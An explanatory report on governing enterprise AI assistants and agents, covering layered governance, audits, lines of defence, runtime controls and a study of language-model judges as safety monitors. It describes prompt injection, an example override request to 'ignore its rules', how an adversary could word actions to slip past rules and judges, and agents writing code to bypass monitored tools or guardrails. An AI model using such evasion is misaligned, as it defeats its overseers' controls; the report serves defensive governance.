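# Layered governance, agent governance and real-time monitoring of generative AI in companies

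## Enterprise chat assistants and agents, and the controls placed on them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. Companies use it mainly in chat assistants and agents, both of which usually run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a chat assistant, an employee types a question and the model returns text for the employee to read and use. A model that only does this is called a chat model. In an agent, the employee hands over a task, and the model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete it. It can look things up in company systems and change things there, for example by closing a support ticket or emailing a customer.

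Governing enterprise chat assistants and agents means deciding what they may do, who is responsible for them, and how to detect failures. A control is any measure that prevents or detects an unwanted event, or limits its damage. Which controls an organisation can apply depends largely on whether it is the developer, which built the underlying model, or the deployer, which puts the AI system to use. A bank that rents a model generally cannot retrain it or inspect its workings, so the bank's controls apply to the text the model receives, the systems it can access, and the handling of its output.

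AI agents are already common in at least one cautious industry, financial services. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth such survey by the Bank of England and the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. About 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times. About 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire, and they reported on themselves, so the 80% figure should not be generalized to all British businesses. Across the wider economy, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology in June 2026, and 18% used large language models.

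### What happens when an employee asks a question

Suppose a clerk in a manufacturer's accounts department asks the company assistant, "What is our rule for invoices that don't match the purchase order?" That question is the user's prompt. Before sending it to the model, the assistant's software adds other text in front of it. Some of this text is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the deployer wrote and the clerk normally never sees, such as "answer only from company policy and name the document". The software also searches the company's files for passages that resemble the question and adds the best few, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model did not learn this company's payment rules in training, so it can answer only because the software has added the relevant page.

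The software sends the whole bundle to the model, the model returns an answer, and the clerk reads it. If the clerk asks a follow-up question, the software typically sends everything again with the earlier exchange added, because the model keeps nothing between calls.

Even this simple arrangement has two weak points. First, the system prompt is a request written in ordinary language, which the model usually follows, but nothing forces it to. Second, if the search runs with wider access rights than the clerk has, the answer to an innocent question may contain a page the clerk was not entitled to open.

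Often the model runs on an outside provider's computers, so the full prompt leaves the company. Along with the clerk's twelve-word question, the provider may receive several pages of internal policy, the system prompt and the conversation so far. It does not receive files that the search did not select, unless it also hosts the document store. The contract largely determines how long the provider keeps the text, whether its staff may read it when they investigate abuse, and whether it may be used to train future models. A company that does not want to send text to a provider can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but must then maintain it.

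Many deployers trust the provider to do its part. Firms in the Bank of England survey said third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems they considered most important. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances, 凤凰网 reported.

### Adding tools, memory and a loop

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as generally able to plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. It describes an agent as having the same core as a chat application: a model, instructions and sometimes a memory, which stores information from earlier sessions or outside sources. The builder then adds planning, tools, and standard protocols for communicating with tools and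 other agents.

A tool is an outside function, such as one that queries a database or sends an email, and a tool call is the model's request to run one. The request is a short piece of structured text that names the function and its inputs. Ordinary software, not the model, reads this text and either runs the function or rejects the request. The software then adds the result to the bundle as text and calls the model again. This cycle, called the loop, continues until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A company can check each request before the software runs the function.

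The clerk could instead give an agent a vaguer instruction: "Find out why this supplier's March invoice is unpaid, and sort it out." The software sends the model the instruction, the system prompt and a list of available tools. The model's first tool call requests the invoice record. The software confirms that the agent's account may read invoices, runs the query and returns the record, which shows that payment is on hold because the invoice bills for 440 parts and the purchase order was for 400. A second call fetches the purchase order. A third searches the department's mailbox and finds a delivery note for 440 parts attached to the supplier's email.

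At this point the agent could write to the supplier, ask the purchasing manager to amend the order, or release the payment. Suppose the model requests the payment. The company requires a person to approve any payment over a certain amount, so the software pauses and sends the request to the manager. The manager approves, the payment goes out, and the agent emails the supplier, stores a note for next time and reports back to the clerk. Nobody specified these steps in advance. If an outside provider runs the model, the invoice, the order and the supplier's email have also gone to that provider, even though the clerk didn't paste them in.

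One of IMDA's case studies describes a routine deployment at Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent. The agent reads each internal request, assesses its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

How much such a system can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person's instruction or approval. The two can vary separately, as in IMDA's example of a software engineering agent. In one configuration, the agent has considerable autonomy in a small action-space because it can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change anything. In another, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. The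 2% figure for British finance concerns only autonomy, so a firm could truthfully report low autonomy for an agent that has a payment tool.

Both chat assistants and agents are open to prompt injection, in which text planted in material the model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. This can happen because the deployer's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent and unaware of the attack. An affected chat assistant returns a misleading answer, which the clerk may not notice. An affected agent can act on the planted text with whatever permissions it holds, which is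 one reason agents need governance of their own. Exposure also depends on what the system reads. IMDA rates an agent that browses the open web as more vulnerable than one confined to an internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Auditors classify controls as preventive, detective or corrective, depending on what they do about an unwanted event. A bank card has all three. The PIN is preventive because it stops a thief from using the card. A text message about an odd purchase abroad is detective because it alerts the owner after the payment has gone through. Cancelling the card and refunding the money are corrective because they limit the loss and recover as much of it as possible.

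For agents, IMDA names three kinds of control as most relevant. Access controls restrict what the agent may see, use or change. Guardrails monitor and constrain its behaviour before, during or after an action. Human approvals require a person to review or approve what it does. IMDA lists logging and monitoring as a separate component, whereas an auditor would count a log that somebody reviews as a detective control. (A log that nobody reviews detects nothing, though it may help an investigator later.)

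The same software can be a preventive or a detective control, depending on its settings. A filter that holds back an outgoing email containing bank details is preventive. In report-only mode, the filter lets the email through and alerts the security team, which makes it detective. Vendors' product names rarely show which mode a customer has turned on.

How much a company can rely on correcting an agent's mistakes depends on whether the action can be undone. In IMDA's example, an agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can rebook it. An email to an outside party is much harder to take back, and leaked information is harder still, because a recipient who deletes the file may already have read it. An agent can also take many steps in the time a reviewer needs to open the first alert, and if a detective control reports only after the last step, the company can only repair the harm. These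 limits explain the interest in runtime controls, which are checks that operate while the system is working.

### Who or what causes the harm

Harm from a company's AI system can begin with an employee who misuses it, an employee who is careless with data, an outsider who manipulates it, or an agent that makes a mistake or goes beyond its instructions. A measure that works well against one of these can be useless against another, so it helps to distinguish them.

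An employee who misuses the system intends to do something the company forbids, such as producing fake receipts for an expense claim or looking up a colleague's salary. Controls designed to keep outsiders out will not help, because this person has a valid login.

Careless employees are usually trying to get work done. For example, someone with a deadline may paste a customer file into a personal chatbot account, which gives the file to a company that has no agreement covering it. Using AI tools or agents for work without the organisation's knowledge or approval is called shadow AI. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises interviews that the cloud provider AWS held with 154 executives. They feared that confidential data would escape through AI systems, often through outside tools that employees use without oversight. AWS sells cloud services to such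 companies, and the executives' fears don't show how often such leaks happen. But the interviews suggest that slow approval contributes to shadow AI, because some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

Official statistics are consistent with this. The ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people reported using AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Part of the gap arises because the first figure includes studying. The second also counts firms rather than people, which gives less weight to large employers, and these are more likely to use AI (49% of businesses with 250 or more employees did). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that workers sometimes use AI in their tasks when their firm has not formally adopted it. Neither source measures how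 much of this use breaks company rules.

An outsider may not need an account to reach the system. Prompt injection works through a document or web page that the system reads during normal work, and a public customer chatbot takes questions from anyone.

An agent can err or overstep without anyone intending harm. IMDA separates erroneous actions, such as fixing an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, such as acting without the human approval that company policy requires. In the invoice example, paying the wrong supplier would be erroneous, while paying the right supplier the correct amount without waiting for the manager would be unauthorised. The instruction "Sort it out" could lead to either. AWS recommends setting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules", according to the company's report, as quoted by Markovic.

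These sources of harm can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If a log entry shows that an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address, a departing salesperson may have told it to, an employee may have attached the wrong file to a legitimate request, the agent may have followed instructions planted in a web page, or the model may have misjudged what the recipient needed. The entry looks the same in every case, and only the preceding steps can show which one occurred. The right response depends on the cause. If planted instructions caused the email, disciplining the employee would be unjust, and retraining the whole department would not prevent it from happening again.

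Misuse also differs from data leakage. Misuse is a person's use of the system for a purpose the deployer forbids. Data leakage is information reaching a person, company or system not entitled to it, by accident or by attack. The employee with the fake receipts misuses the assistant but leaks nothing. When the clerk asks a policy question and gets back a page of payroll data, data has leaked within the company without any misuse. The salesperson who extracts the customer list for a competitor both misuses the system and leaks data. A monitor that checks only for forbidden requests would miss the clerk's case, and one that checks only for data leaving the network would miss both the clerk's case and the fake receipts.

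Entitlement can also depend on the account used, which confuses many employees. Pasting a supplier contract into the company's approved assistant sends it to an outside provider, but this is not a leak if the company's agreement with the provider covers that kind of document and the company is free to share it. Pasting the same contract into a personal account with the same provider can be a leak, even if no person ever reads it.

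## What layered governance means

People who recommend "layered" governance for AI can mean four things. Some mean layers of norms, from technical standards up to the law. Auditors mean separate examinations of the company that built a model, the model itself and the product that uses it. Risk managers mean groups of staff who check each other's work, and security engineers mean a series of technical controls that a harmful request must get past. A company can have plenty of one kind and none of another, so when a supplier or board member says that governance is layered, it helps to ask which kind they mean.

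An invented case helps to tell them apart. A broadband company rents a language model from an AI developer and uses it to run a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about bills, looks up the customer's account, and can add a goodwill credit of up to £30 after a fault. That makes it an agent, although one with a limited range of actions. In its first year, the assistant gives a customer another customer's address during a chat. Over several months that year, it also gives credits more often to people who write fluent English than to people with the same complaint who don't.

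### Layers of norms

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) is more about governments and society than about companies. Gasser and Almeida thought that lists of issues such as privacy, safety and jobs were not enough to design a system of governance, especially when only a few experts understood the technology. They borrowed their solution from engineers, who make a complex system manageable by dividing it into modules that depend on each other as little as possible. Layering arranges these modules one above another, as in computer networks, where the author of an email program doesn't need to know whether a message will travel by cable or radio.

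Their model has three layers between society and AI applications. The technical layer at the bottom consists of algorithms and data, and principles for them, such as accuracy and auditability. Above it is an ethical layer, whose principles apply to every kind of AI system. Gasser and Almeida give the example of an insurer whose software would violate the principle of equal treatment by charging some people more because of their age or gender. The social and legal layer at the top creates institutions and assigns responsibility for regulation, for instance to a body that certifies AI systems. Engineers and standards bodies do most of the work at the bottom, and legislators and regulators do most of it at the top. Gasser and Almeida expected standards to come first and legislation to follow as the applications matured.

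For the broadband company, the technical layer includes a standard for how reliably the assistant must match a customer to an account. The ethical layer includes a rule that customers with the same complaint get the same treatment, and the legal layer includes data protection and consumer law. These norms define what counts as a failure. Without the rule on equal treatment, there would be no reason to call the pattern of credits a fault, because every credit was under £30 and the software did what its designers intended. But norms don't prevent failures by themselves, and even an excellent written rule about customers' addresses might not have stopped the assistant from giving one away.

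### Layers of audit

An audit is a structured, independent assessment of whether something meets applicable standards, laws or norms. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes three audits for a system that one company builds and many others adapt, arguing that no single audit can cover it.

A governance audit examines the organisation that developed the model. Auditors review the developer's procedures and incentives, document how it developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. This can uncover careless sourcing of training data, or a risk that no one at the developer is assigned to manage.

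In a model audit, auditors test a model after its initial training and before anyone builds a product on it. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least how well it performs, how it handles unexpected input, and how easily someone could extract training data from it. A weakness in the model can reach every product that uses it, so finding it once at this stage is more efficient than having each customer discover it separately.

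An application audit examines the finished product. In one part, auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and consistent with the uses the developer intended for the model. In the other, they ignore the design and look only at the product's effects on people. This is the audit most likely to catch the broadband company's unequal credits. A model audit might show that the model handles some groups' writing less well, but Mökander and colleagues point out that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and jurisdiction, which a model auditor doesn't know.

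The audits also supply each other with information. The model audit should produce a list of known limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the company building the product took them into account. If the list included weaker performance on non-native English, the auditor would ask the broadband company for its tests with such customers. If the developer published no list, the auditor would have nothing to compare the product with. Records of what happens in real products should also go back to the developer to inform the next version of the model.

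Most audits, however, examine a system only once or at intervals. Mökander and colleagues want application audits to continue after launch, but even a good continuous audit would probably find the leaked address only after the customer had read it. They also considered adding governance audits of companies that build products on other firms' models, but left them out to keep the scheme practical. As a result, none of their three audits would check whether anyone at the broadband company is in charge of the assistant.

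### Layers of responsibility

The three lines of defence is a standard model in risk management. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and most large companies outside the technology industry probably use some version of it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it, although the survey excluded people who had never heard of it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) explains how AI companies could adopt it.

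The first line is the people who provide a product or service and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists, such as the risk management and compliance teams, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge its work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors on whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. The board oversees all three lines. Outside auditors can supplement internal audit but don't replace it, partly because they know less about the company.

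At the developers Schuett was writing about, the first line runs from product managers and research leads up to the executive in charge of technology or science. In the broadband company, it is the head of customer service and the team that configures the assistant. The second line includes the data protection officer and a risk team, which might require monthly tests of who gets credits. Internal audit later checks that the tests took place and that someone acted on the results. People with the same job title can belong to different lines. Schuett notes that a legal team is part of the first line if it makes the decisions about compliance, and part of the second if it only advises.

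This arrangement is good at catching a risk that each team assumes another is handling. The customer-service team may assume that the risk team is testing for unfair treatment, while the risk team assumes that the developer tested for it before selling the model. An audit of the application might reveal the unfair credits, but not necessarily why nobody had looked for them. The three lines can also expose a procedure that exists but doesn't work. They can't act within a single conversation, because they rely on meetings, reports and reviews.

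### Stacked technical controls

Security engineers use the term defence in depth for a series of controls arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The broadband company might restrict the assistant's account search to the logged-in customer, scan incoming messages for attempts to manipulate the assistant, block any credit over £30, and have a second model check each reply for other people's personal data. Engineers set up these controls, and software applies them to every conversation.

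Either the restricted search or the check on replies could have stopped the address before the customer saw it, which no norm, audit or committee could have done. A more accurate model might not have helped, because the address was correct but shown to the wrong person. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for company AI systems, distinguishes authorisation failures like this one from failures in the model's performance. It also uses "governance layer" in the singular, to mean a set of technical services that control what AI systems across a company retrieve, remember and do. This is another reason to ask what someone means by "layer".

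The same controls would have let through every unfair credit, because each was within the limit. Software could compare credits across customers, but only if someone had decided that this mattered and asked for it.

The four kinds of governance also differ in how their layers relate. Gasser and Almeida's technical layer is a foundation for the ethical and legal ones. Information passes between Mökander and colleagues' audits. Each line of defence after the first supervises people closer to the product. Only technical controls back each other up in the sense that if one misses a harmful message, the next may still catch it.

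### What the deployer controls

A deployer that rents its model can do much more about some of these layers than others, mainly because each audit requires different access. Mökander and colleagues say that a governance audit requires access to the developer's staff, premises and documents, and a model audit requires access to the model's internals and training data. An application audit usually needs only the connection that any customer of the product has. A deployer can therefore commission an application audit on its own, but has to rely on the developer for the other two.

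| | What the broadband company decides or checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Its own rules on fair treatment, and how it follows the law | How the developer chose its training data and principles |
| Governance audit | Whether to ask for a report before signing the contract | Nearly everything, including whether the report is complete |
| Model audit | Its own tests with typical customer questions | Resistance to unusual attacks, and the security of training data |
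| Application audit | The assistant's purpose, and its effects on customers | The developer's list of the model's limitations |
| Three lines | Who runs, challenges and audits the assistant | Whether the developer has anything similar |
| Technical controls | Account access, the credit limit, checks on messages and replies | The supplier's own filters, and which model version answers |

The final item in the table came up in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested language models as safety checks. Yang sent batches of an agent's proposed actions to several models, which judged whether each action should go ahead. In 50 of one model's 112 batches, the supplier's service used an older version than the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the version name recorded with each reply.

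Versions of a model can differ greatly at such work. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 actions it should have blocked, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one run and 38 in another. A broadband company that tested its check on replies in March could have a considerably weaker check by June without changing anything itself. The company can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version, recording which version answered, and repeating its tests after a change.

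Most firms in the Bank of England survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. A contract can replace some of this trust with obligations, such as giving notice of new versions and sharing audit reports. But Mökander and colleagues acknowledged that there was no established system of independent auditors for generative AI, so the report a deployer asks for may not exist, or the supplier may have chosen and paid the auditor.

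### Microsoft's four layers

Technology companies now offer their own layered schemes. In November 2026, Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* proposed four layers. Constitutional governance covers the principles an agent must obey, and knowledge governance covers what information it may access and trust. Model governance covers which model should handle each request, and decision governance covers what the agent decided and did, and whether anyone can audit it.

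The post explains how to set up the layers in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. The constitutional layer, for example, uses guardrails. Each control in a guardrail specifies a risk, at what point the software should look for it, and what to do if it appears. The four possible points are the user's message, the agent's tool call, the information the tool returns, and the agent's reply. If a customer told the broadband assistant to ignore its rules and credit £500, a guardrail could react to the message, and if that failed, to the tool call requesting the credit. For knowledge governance, Foundry can restrict a search to documents the user is entitled to see.

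This scheme consists mostly of technical controls, with norms that determine what they should enforce and records that an auditor could use later. Its most useful point for a deployer is that a principle should not exist only as a sentence in the system prompt, which the model may not follow. But none of the four questions covers who in the company is responsible for the answers, so the scheme can't replace the three lines of defence. It is also a supplier's proposal for using its own product, and a customer that sets up every layer in Foundry depends on that supplier for all of them, and perhaps on one administrator.

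### Do more layers mean less risk?

The usual argument for stacking controls is that none of them is completely reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers of advanced AI should use several safety techniques, because no single technique guarantees enough safety, while a combination can remain safe even if some of its techniques fail. Such a combination is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which harm gets through only where the holes line up. The conclusion that another slice always makes the stack safer depends on several premises, any of which can be false.

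Layers can back each other up only if they check the same event. A law, an internal audit and a message filter may all be valuable, but a harmful message doesn't pass through all three on its way to the customer. Even Microsoft's four checkpoints don't always give four chances to catch an error. If the account system returns the wrong address, only the checks on the tool's response and the final reply can catch it, because nothing was wrong with the question or the search that came before.

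Another premise is that the added layer catches a useful share of the harm this company faces. Yang tested a set of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an agent's proposed action. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two collections of test cases, but 53% in a third, which covered cloud systems that the rules were not designed for. A supplier's miss rate from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

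The third premise is the one that the arithmetic depends on. For any two checks A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose that A and B each miss 10% of harmful messages, and 1,000 harmful messages arrive. A misses 100 of them. If B's failures are independent of A's, B misses 10% of those 100, so 10 messages (1%) get through. If B misses all 100, they all get through (10%), and B has added nothing. If B misses half of them, 50 get through (5%). If B catches everything A missed, none get through. In every case, the two suppliers could truthfully advertise a 10% miss rate.

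People who multiply the separate miss rates of two, three or four layers are assuming independence, often without noticing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls defence in depth the least examined principle in this field, because "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the layers have in common, and they can have a good deal in common:

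- They may use the same model. If the broadband company asks the model that wrote a reply to check it as well, a message that confused it the first time may confuse it again.
- They may rely on the same data. If the customer database attaches the wrong address to an account, the restricted search will return it, and a check that compares the reply with the database will approve it.
- They may have the same administrator. One person's mistake, or one stolen password, can then turn off several controls that work in entirely different ways.
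- They may have the same blind spot. Two filters from different suppliers can both fail on messages in Welsh if neither supplier tested them in Welsh.

Yang measured how often software checks on agents' actions miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The checks were a set of rules and four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560, or 10.5%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of these actions. Instead, both missed 29, or 5.2%, which is about half of each judge's misses.

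Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, slightly more than the judge did. Together, the rules and one of those judges missed only 7 of the 560, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers, *n*, using

*n* = ln P(all miss) / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two equally good layers, *n* is 2 if their failures are independent and 1 if they coincide completely. The two judges come to about 1.3, and the rules and the judge to about 2.1. On a stricter count, in which sending an action to a human doesn't count as catching it, every pair of judges came to between 1.2 and 1.4, and every pairing of the rules with a judge to between 1.9 and 2.1.

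Using a second judge from another company did little to help. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its failures overlapped with those of the American models about as much as theirs did with each other. Some actions may be difficult for any language model to judge, which could explain between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how Yang estimated difficulty. The data aren't enough to determine what explains the rest.

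Ordinary software has shown similar results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write code for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

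Yang's experiment also shows that adding the most accurate check is not always the best way to improve a stack. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, on the stricter count. But any three judges combined with the improved rules caught no more than they did with the original rules, because the judges already caught the additional actions the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, but it caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed.

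These figures support mixing different kinds of check, but Yang tested formally whether rules and judges are independent and could not establish it. The test cases and the rules came from the same project, which had used some of the cases to improve the rules. On another team's collection, where every check missed most of the harmful actions, the combination of rules and judges was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No one in the experiment adapted their attacks to the checks, either. Someone who has seen the rules could word a harmful action so that it triggers none of them, and then concentrate on getting past the judge.

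Adding a layer can also do harm, which weakens the argument for more layers. Each layer can raise false alarms, and these add up. If two checks each wrongly stop 5% of harmless replies, together they stop between 5%, if they stop the same replies, and 10%, if they stop entirely different ones. Making the checks more independent therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms. A layer can also refer decisions to a human when nobody is available to review them. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if these referrals count as caught, but 9.8% if nobody reviews them and they go ahead. Where a human does review them, that person may make some of the same mistakes as the software.

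For the broadband company, this means a fifth control is worth adding only if it catches something the first four miss, without blocking too many customers. The company can find out by running the same harmful examples through every control and counting the ones that all of them let through.

### Blurred responsibility and paperwork

Critics of layered governance also say that it leaves nobody in charge. As Schuett reports, Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote of the three lines of defence that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This could happen at the broadband company. The head of customer service might launch the assistant because the risk team hasn't objected, even though the team sees only what the head of customer service chooses to send it. Internal audit might assume that both have done their work, and all three might assume that the supplier tested the model.

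Other critics have found that first-line staff often have incentives to put profit ahead of managing risk, and that the second line may lack the expertise or independence to challenge them. Agents can make the problem harder. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that agents spread a decision and the evidence about it across many steps, which makes it unclear who was responsible.

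Defenders reply that the three lines are meant to assign responsibilities that would otherwise remain vague, and that the failures come from applying the model badly. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives or creating a separate AI risk team, since both can dilute responsibility. For the broadband company, that would mean naming one person who answers for the assistant, including the parts the supplier runs, and giving the others defined duties to advise or check.

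This is sensible, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger decline in risk than managers of other units, though that does not mean their units had fewer failures.

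Another objection is that layers produce documents instead of protection. Solozobov argues that after an automated system fails, organisations often find that they can't show what happened or why, even with governance arrangements that met every formal requirement. Problems can also pass from one layer to the next. An auditor who relies on the company's records can't detect what they omit, however many people approve the audit report. Mökander and colleagues warn that once auditors widely adopt a measure, companies may learn to score well on it without becoming safer.

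Public evidence from companies does little to answer this objection. *The CASE Framework* (2026) scored 35 publicly described deployments of agents on its own four-layer scheme. The typical company had some evidence of governance in three of the layers, but none of the 35 had any in the remaining layer, which covers interactions among many agents. Companies rarely publish details of their controls, so *The CASE Framework* treats its scores as minimums. For the same reason, the scores can't show how much of the governance companies describe works.

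Vendors reply that software can now enforce the policies. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a Microsoft design that connects written policy with controls on running systems, monitoring, and evidence for auditors. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* recommends enforcing controls while agents run, testing agents by attacking them, and checking that every agent in the company has the required controls. Such enforcement answers the objection in principle, since a control that blocks a message is more than paperwork. But it doesn't show that a particular customer's controls work, and a screen confirming that a control is switched on can itself become paperwork.

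Trying to break the controls is more convincing. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, built a small insurance-claims agent on Microsoft's platform and ran five drills against it. Each check records a pass, a failure or a gap, and who enforces the limit, so a customer can see which protections come with the platform.

The broadband company could do something similar in a test copy of its assistant. A tester logs in as one customer, asks for another's address, and notes which control stops the request. The tester then turns that control off and tries again to see whether another control stops it. To check the credits, the tester submits the same complaints in fluent and in broken English and compares the amounts. If they differ, the company also learns whether anyone is responsible for fixing the problem.

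## How governing an agent differs from governing a chat model

Governing a chat model means governing an answer that a person then uses, whereas governing an agent means governing an action and the sequence of actions it belongs to. If a customer asks the broadband company's assistant when their contract ends, it gives an answer, and the customer decides what to do with it. If the customer complains about a fault, the assistant can add a credit, which changes the account whether or not anyone reads the reply.

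The sequence matters because steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together. The company blocks any credit over £30, but an agent could still give one customer ten £30 credits, or £300 in total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be routine, but together they could leak confidential data, and nobody could detect this by inspecting either step alone.

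The person who reads a chat model's answer is an informal control, because someone who knows the business may notice a mistake before acting on it. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), existing governance frameworks suit AI systems whose output a human operator reviews. An agent's tool call goes to software that carries it out, so the deployer needs some other check at that point.

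| | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object governed | An answer that a person then uses | An action, and the sequence it belongs to |
| Moment of control | Before the person receives the answer or acts on it | Before each action takes effect |
| Evidence kept | The prompt, any retrieved text and the answer | Every step in order, with its inputs, result and any approval |
| Who answers for harm | The deployer, and often the person who relied on the answer | The deployer, through a named owner and anyone who approved the action |

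"Answers for harm" here means accountability within the organisation. Legal liability depends on the country and the contract.

### Action-space and autonomy

Agents also differ from one another. IMDA's framework (version 1.5, 2026) compares them by action-space, which depends on an agent's tools and permissions, and by autonomy, which is how far the agent decides its own steps towards a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and how closely people are involved.

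IMDA places four versions of a software engineering agent on these scales:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files in a folder but needs approval to read one; can't change files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; can't change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and puts it into live use independently |

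A company can estimate an agent's action space by checking which systems its tools can reach and whether they can change anything there. This is harder for a computer-use agent, which operates an ordinary computer and browser by clicking and typing. It can do almost anything a person could do with the same machine and logins, so the company learns little from a list of its tools.

In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions and whether they can be reversed affect how bad a failure would be, while autonomy affects how likely one is. Taking away an agent's payment tool therefore limits the damage even if the model makes as many mistakes as before. Requiring approval may catch some of those mistakes, but any the approver misses do just as much damage.

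*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy differently from IMDA, as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. An agent that follows a detailed procedure overnight without pausing could count as highly autonomous by that definition, but less so by IMDA's, because it decides little for itself. A company that sets a limit on autonomy should specify which definition it is using.

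### Why older controls fall short

Kaptein and colleagues list five properties that distinguish agents from the systems companies designed their existing controls for. They discuss the weaknesses of those controls separately from the properties, but each property undermines at least one control.

An agent is non-deterministic, so it may take different steps when given the same task twice. This makes testing before launch less reliable, because passing a test shows only that the agent behaved acceptably that time. Chat models vary too, but a person usually still reads their answers. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* adds that a one-off benchmark isn't enough if an agent's obedience to rules also changes with the pressures around it.

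An agent also chooses its tools while it works. Conventional workflow software calls systems in an order set by a programmer, so a reviewer can approve the process in advance. An agent with ten tools can make a series of five calls in 100,000 ways, before counting different inputs. Ordinary access control doesn't solve this because it grants each permission separately, so an agent allowed to read a customer database and send email can leak the data.

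The number of steps in a task also varies, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen it range from a handful to thousands. This makes human approval harder to rely on, because a company's many agents can generate more approval requests than its staff can meaningfully review.

Some agents can modify themselves. An agent that can write and run code could write its own function for sending email and bypass the email tool that the company monitors. It may also be able to write code that avoids guardrails running inside the agent. Kaptein and colleagues call this an emerging concern, because most agents that companies use can't run code without restrictions.

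Finally, agents pass work and information to each other. Controls that examine one agent at a time can therefore miss violations, because two agents can each follow their own rules and still break a company rule together.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, emphasise how agents come into existence. They give three properties, one of which overlaps with Kaptein and colleagues' list:

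- Agents are short-lived, and one may exist only for a single task. This defeats identity management designed for employees, who join, change jobs and leave. If a person must register every agent, staff will skip the step or wait for it. Lending the agent an employee's login avoids the wait, but the logs then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.
- Agents choose their own actions, including the details of each request. This defeats a gateway, which is software that permits or refuses connections to a company system. A gateway can let an agent reach the payments system, but it usually can't judge whether the agent should pay this supplier this amount.
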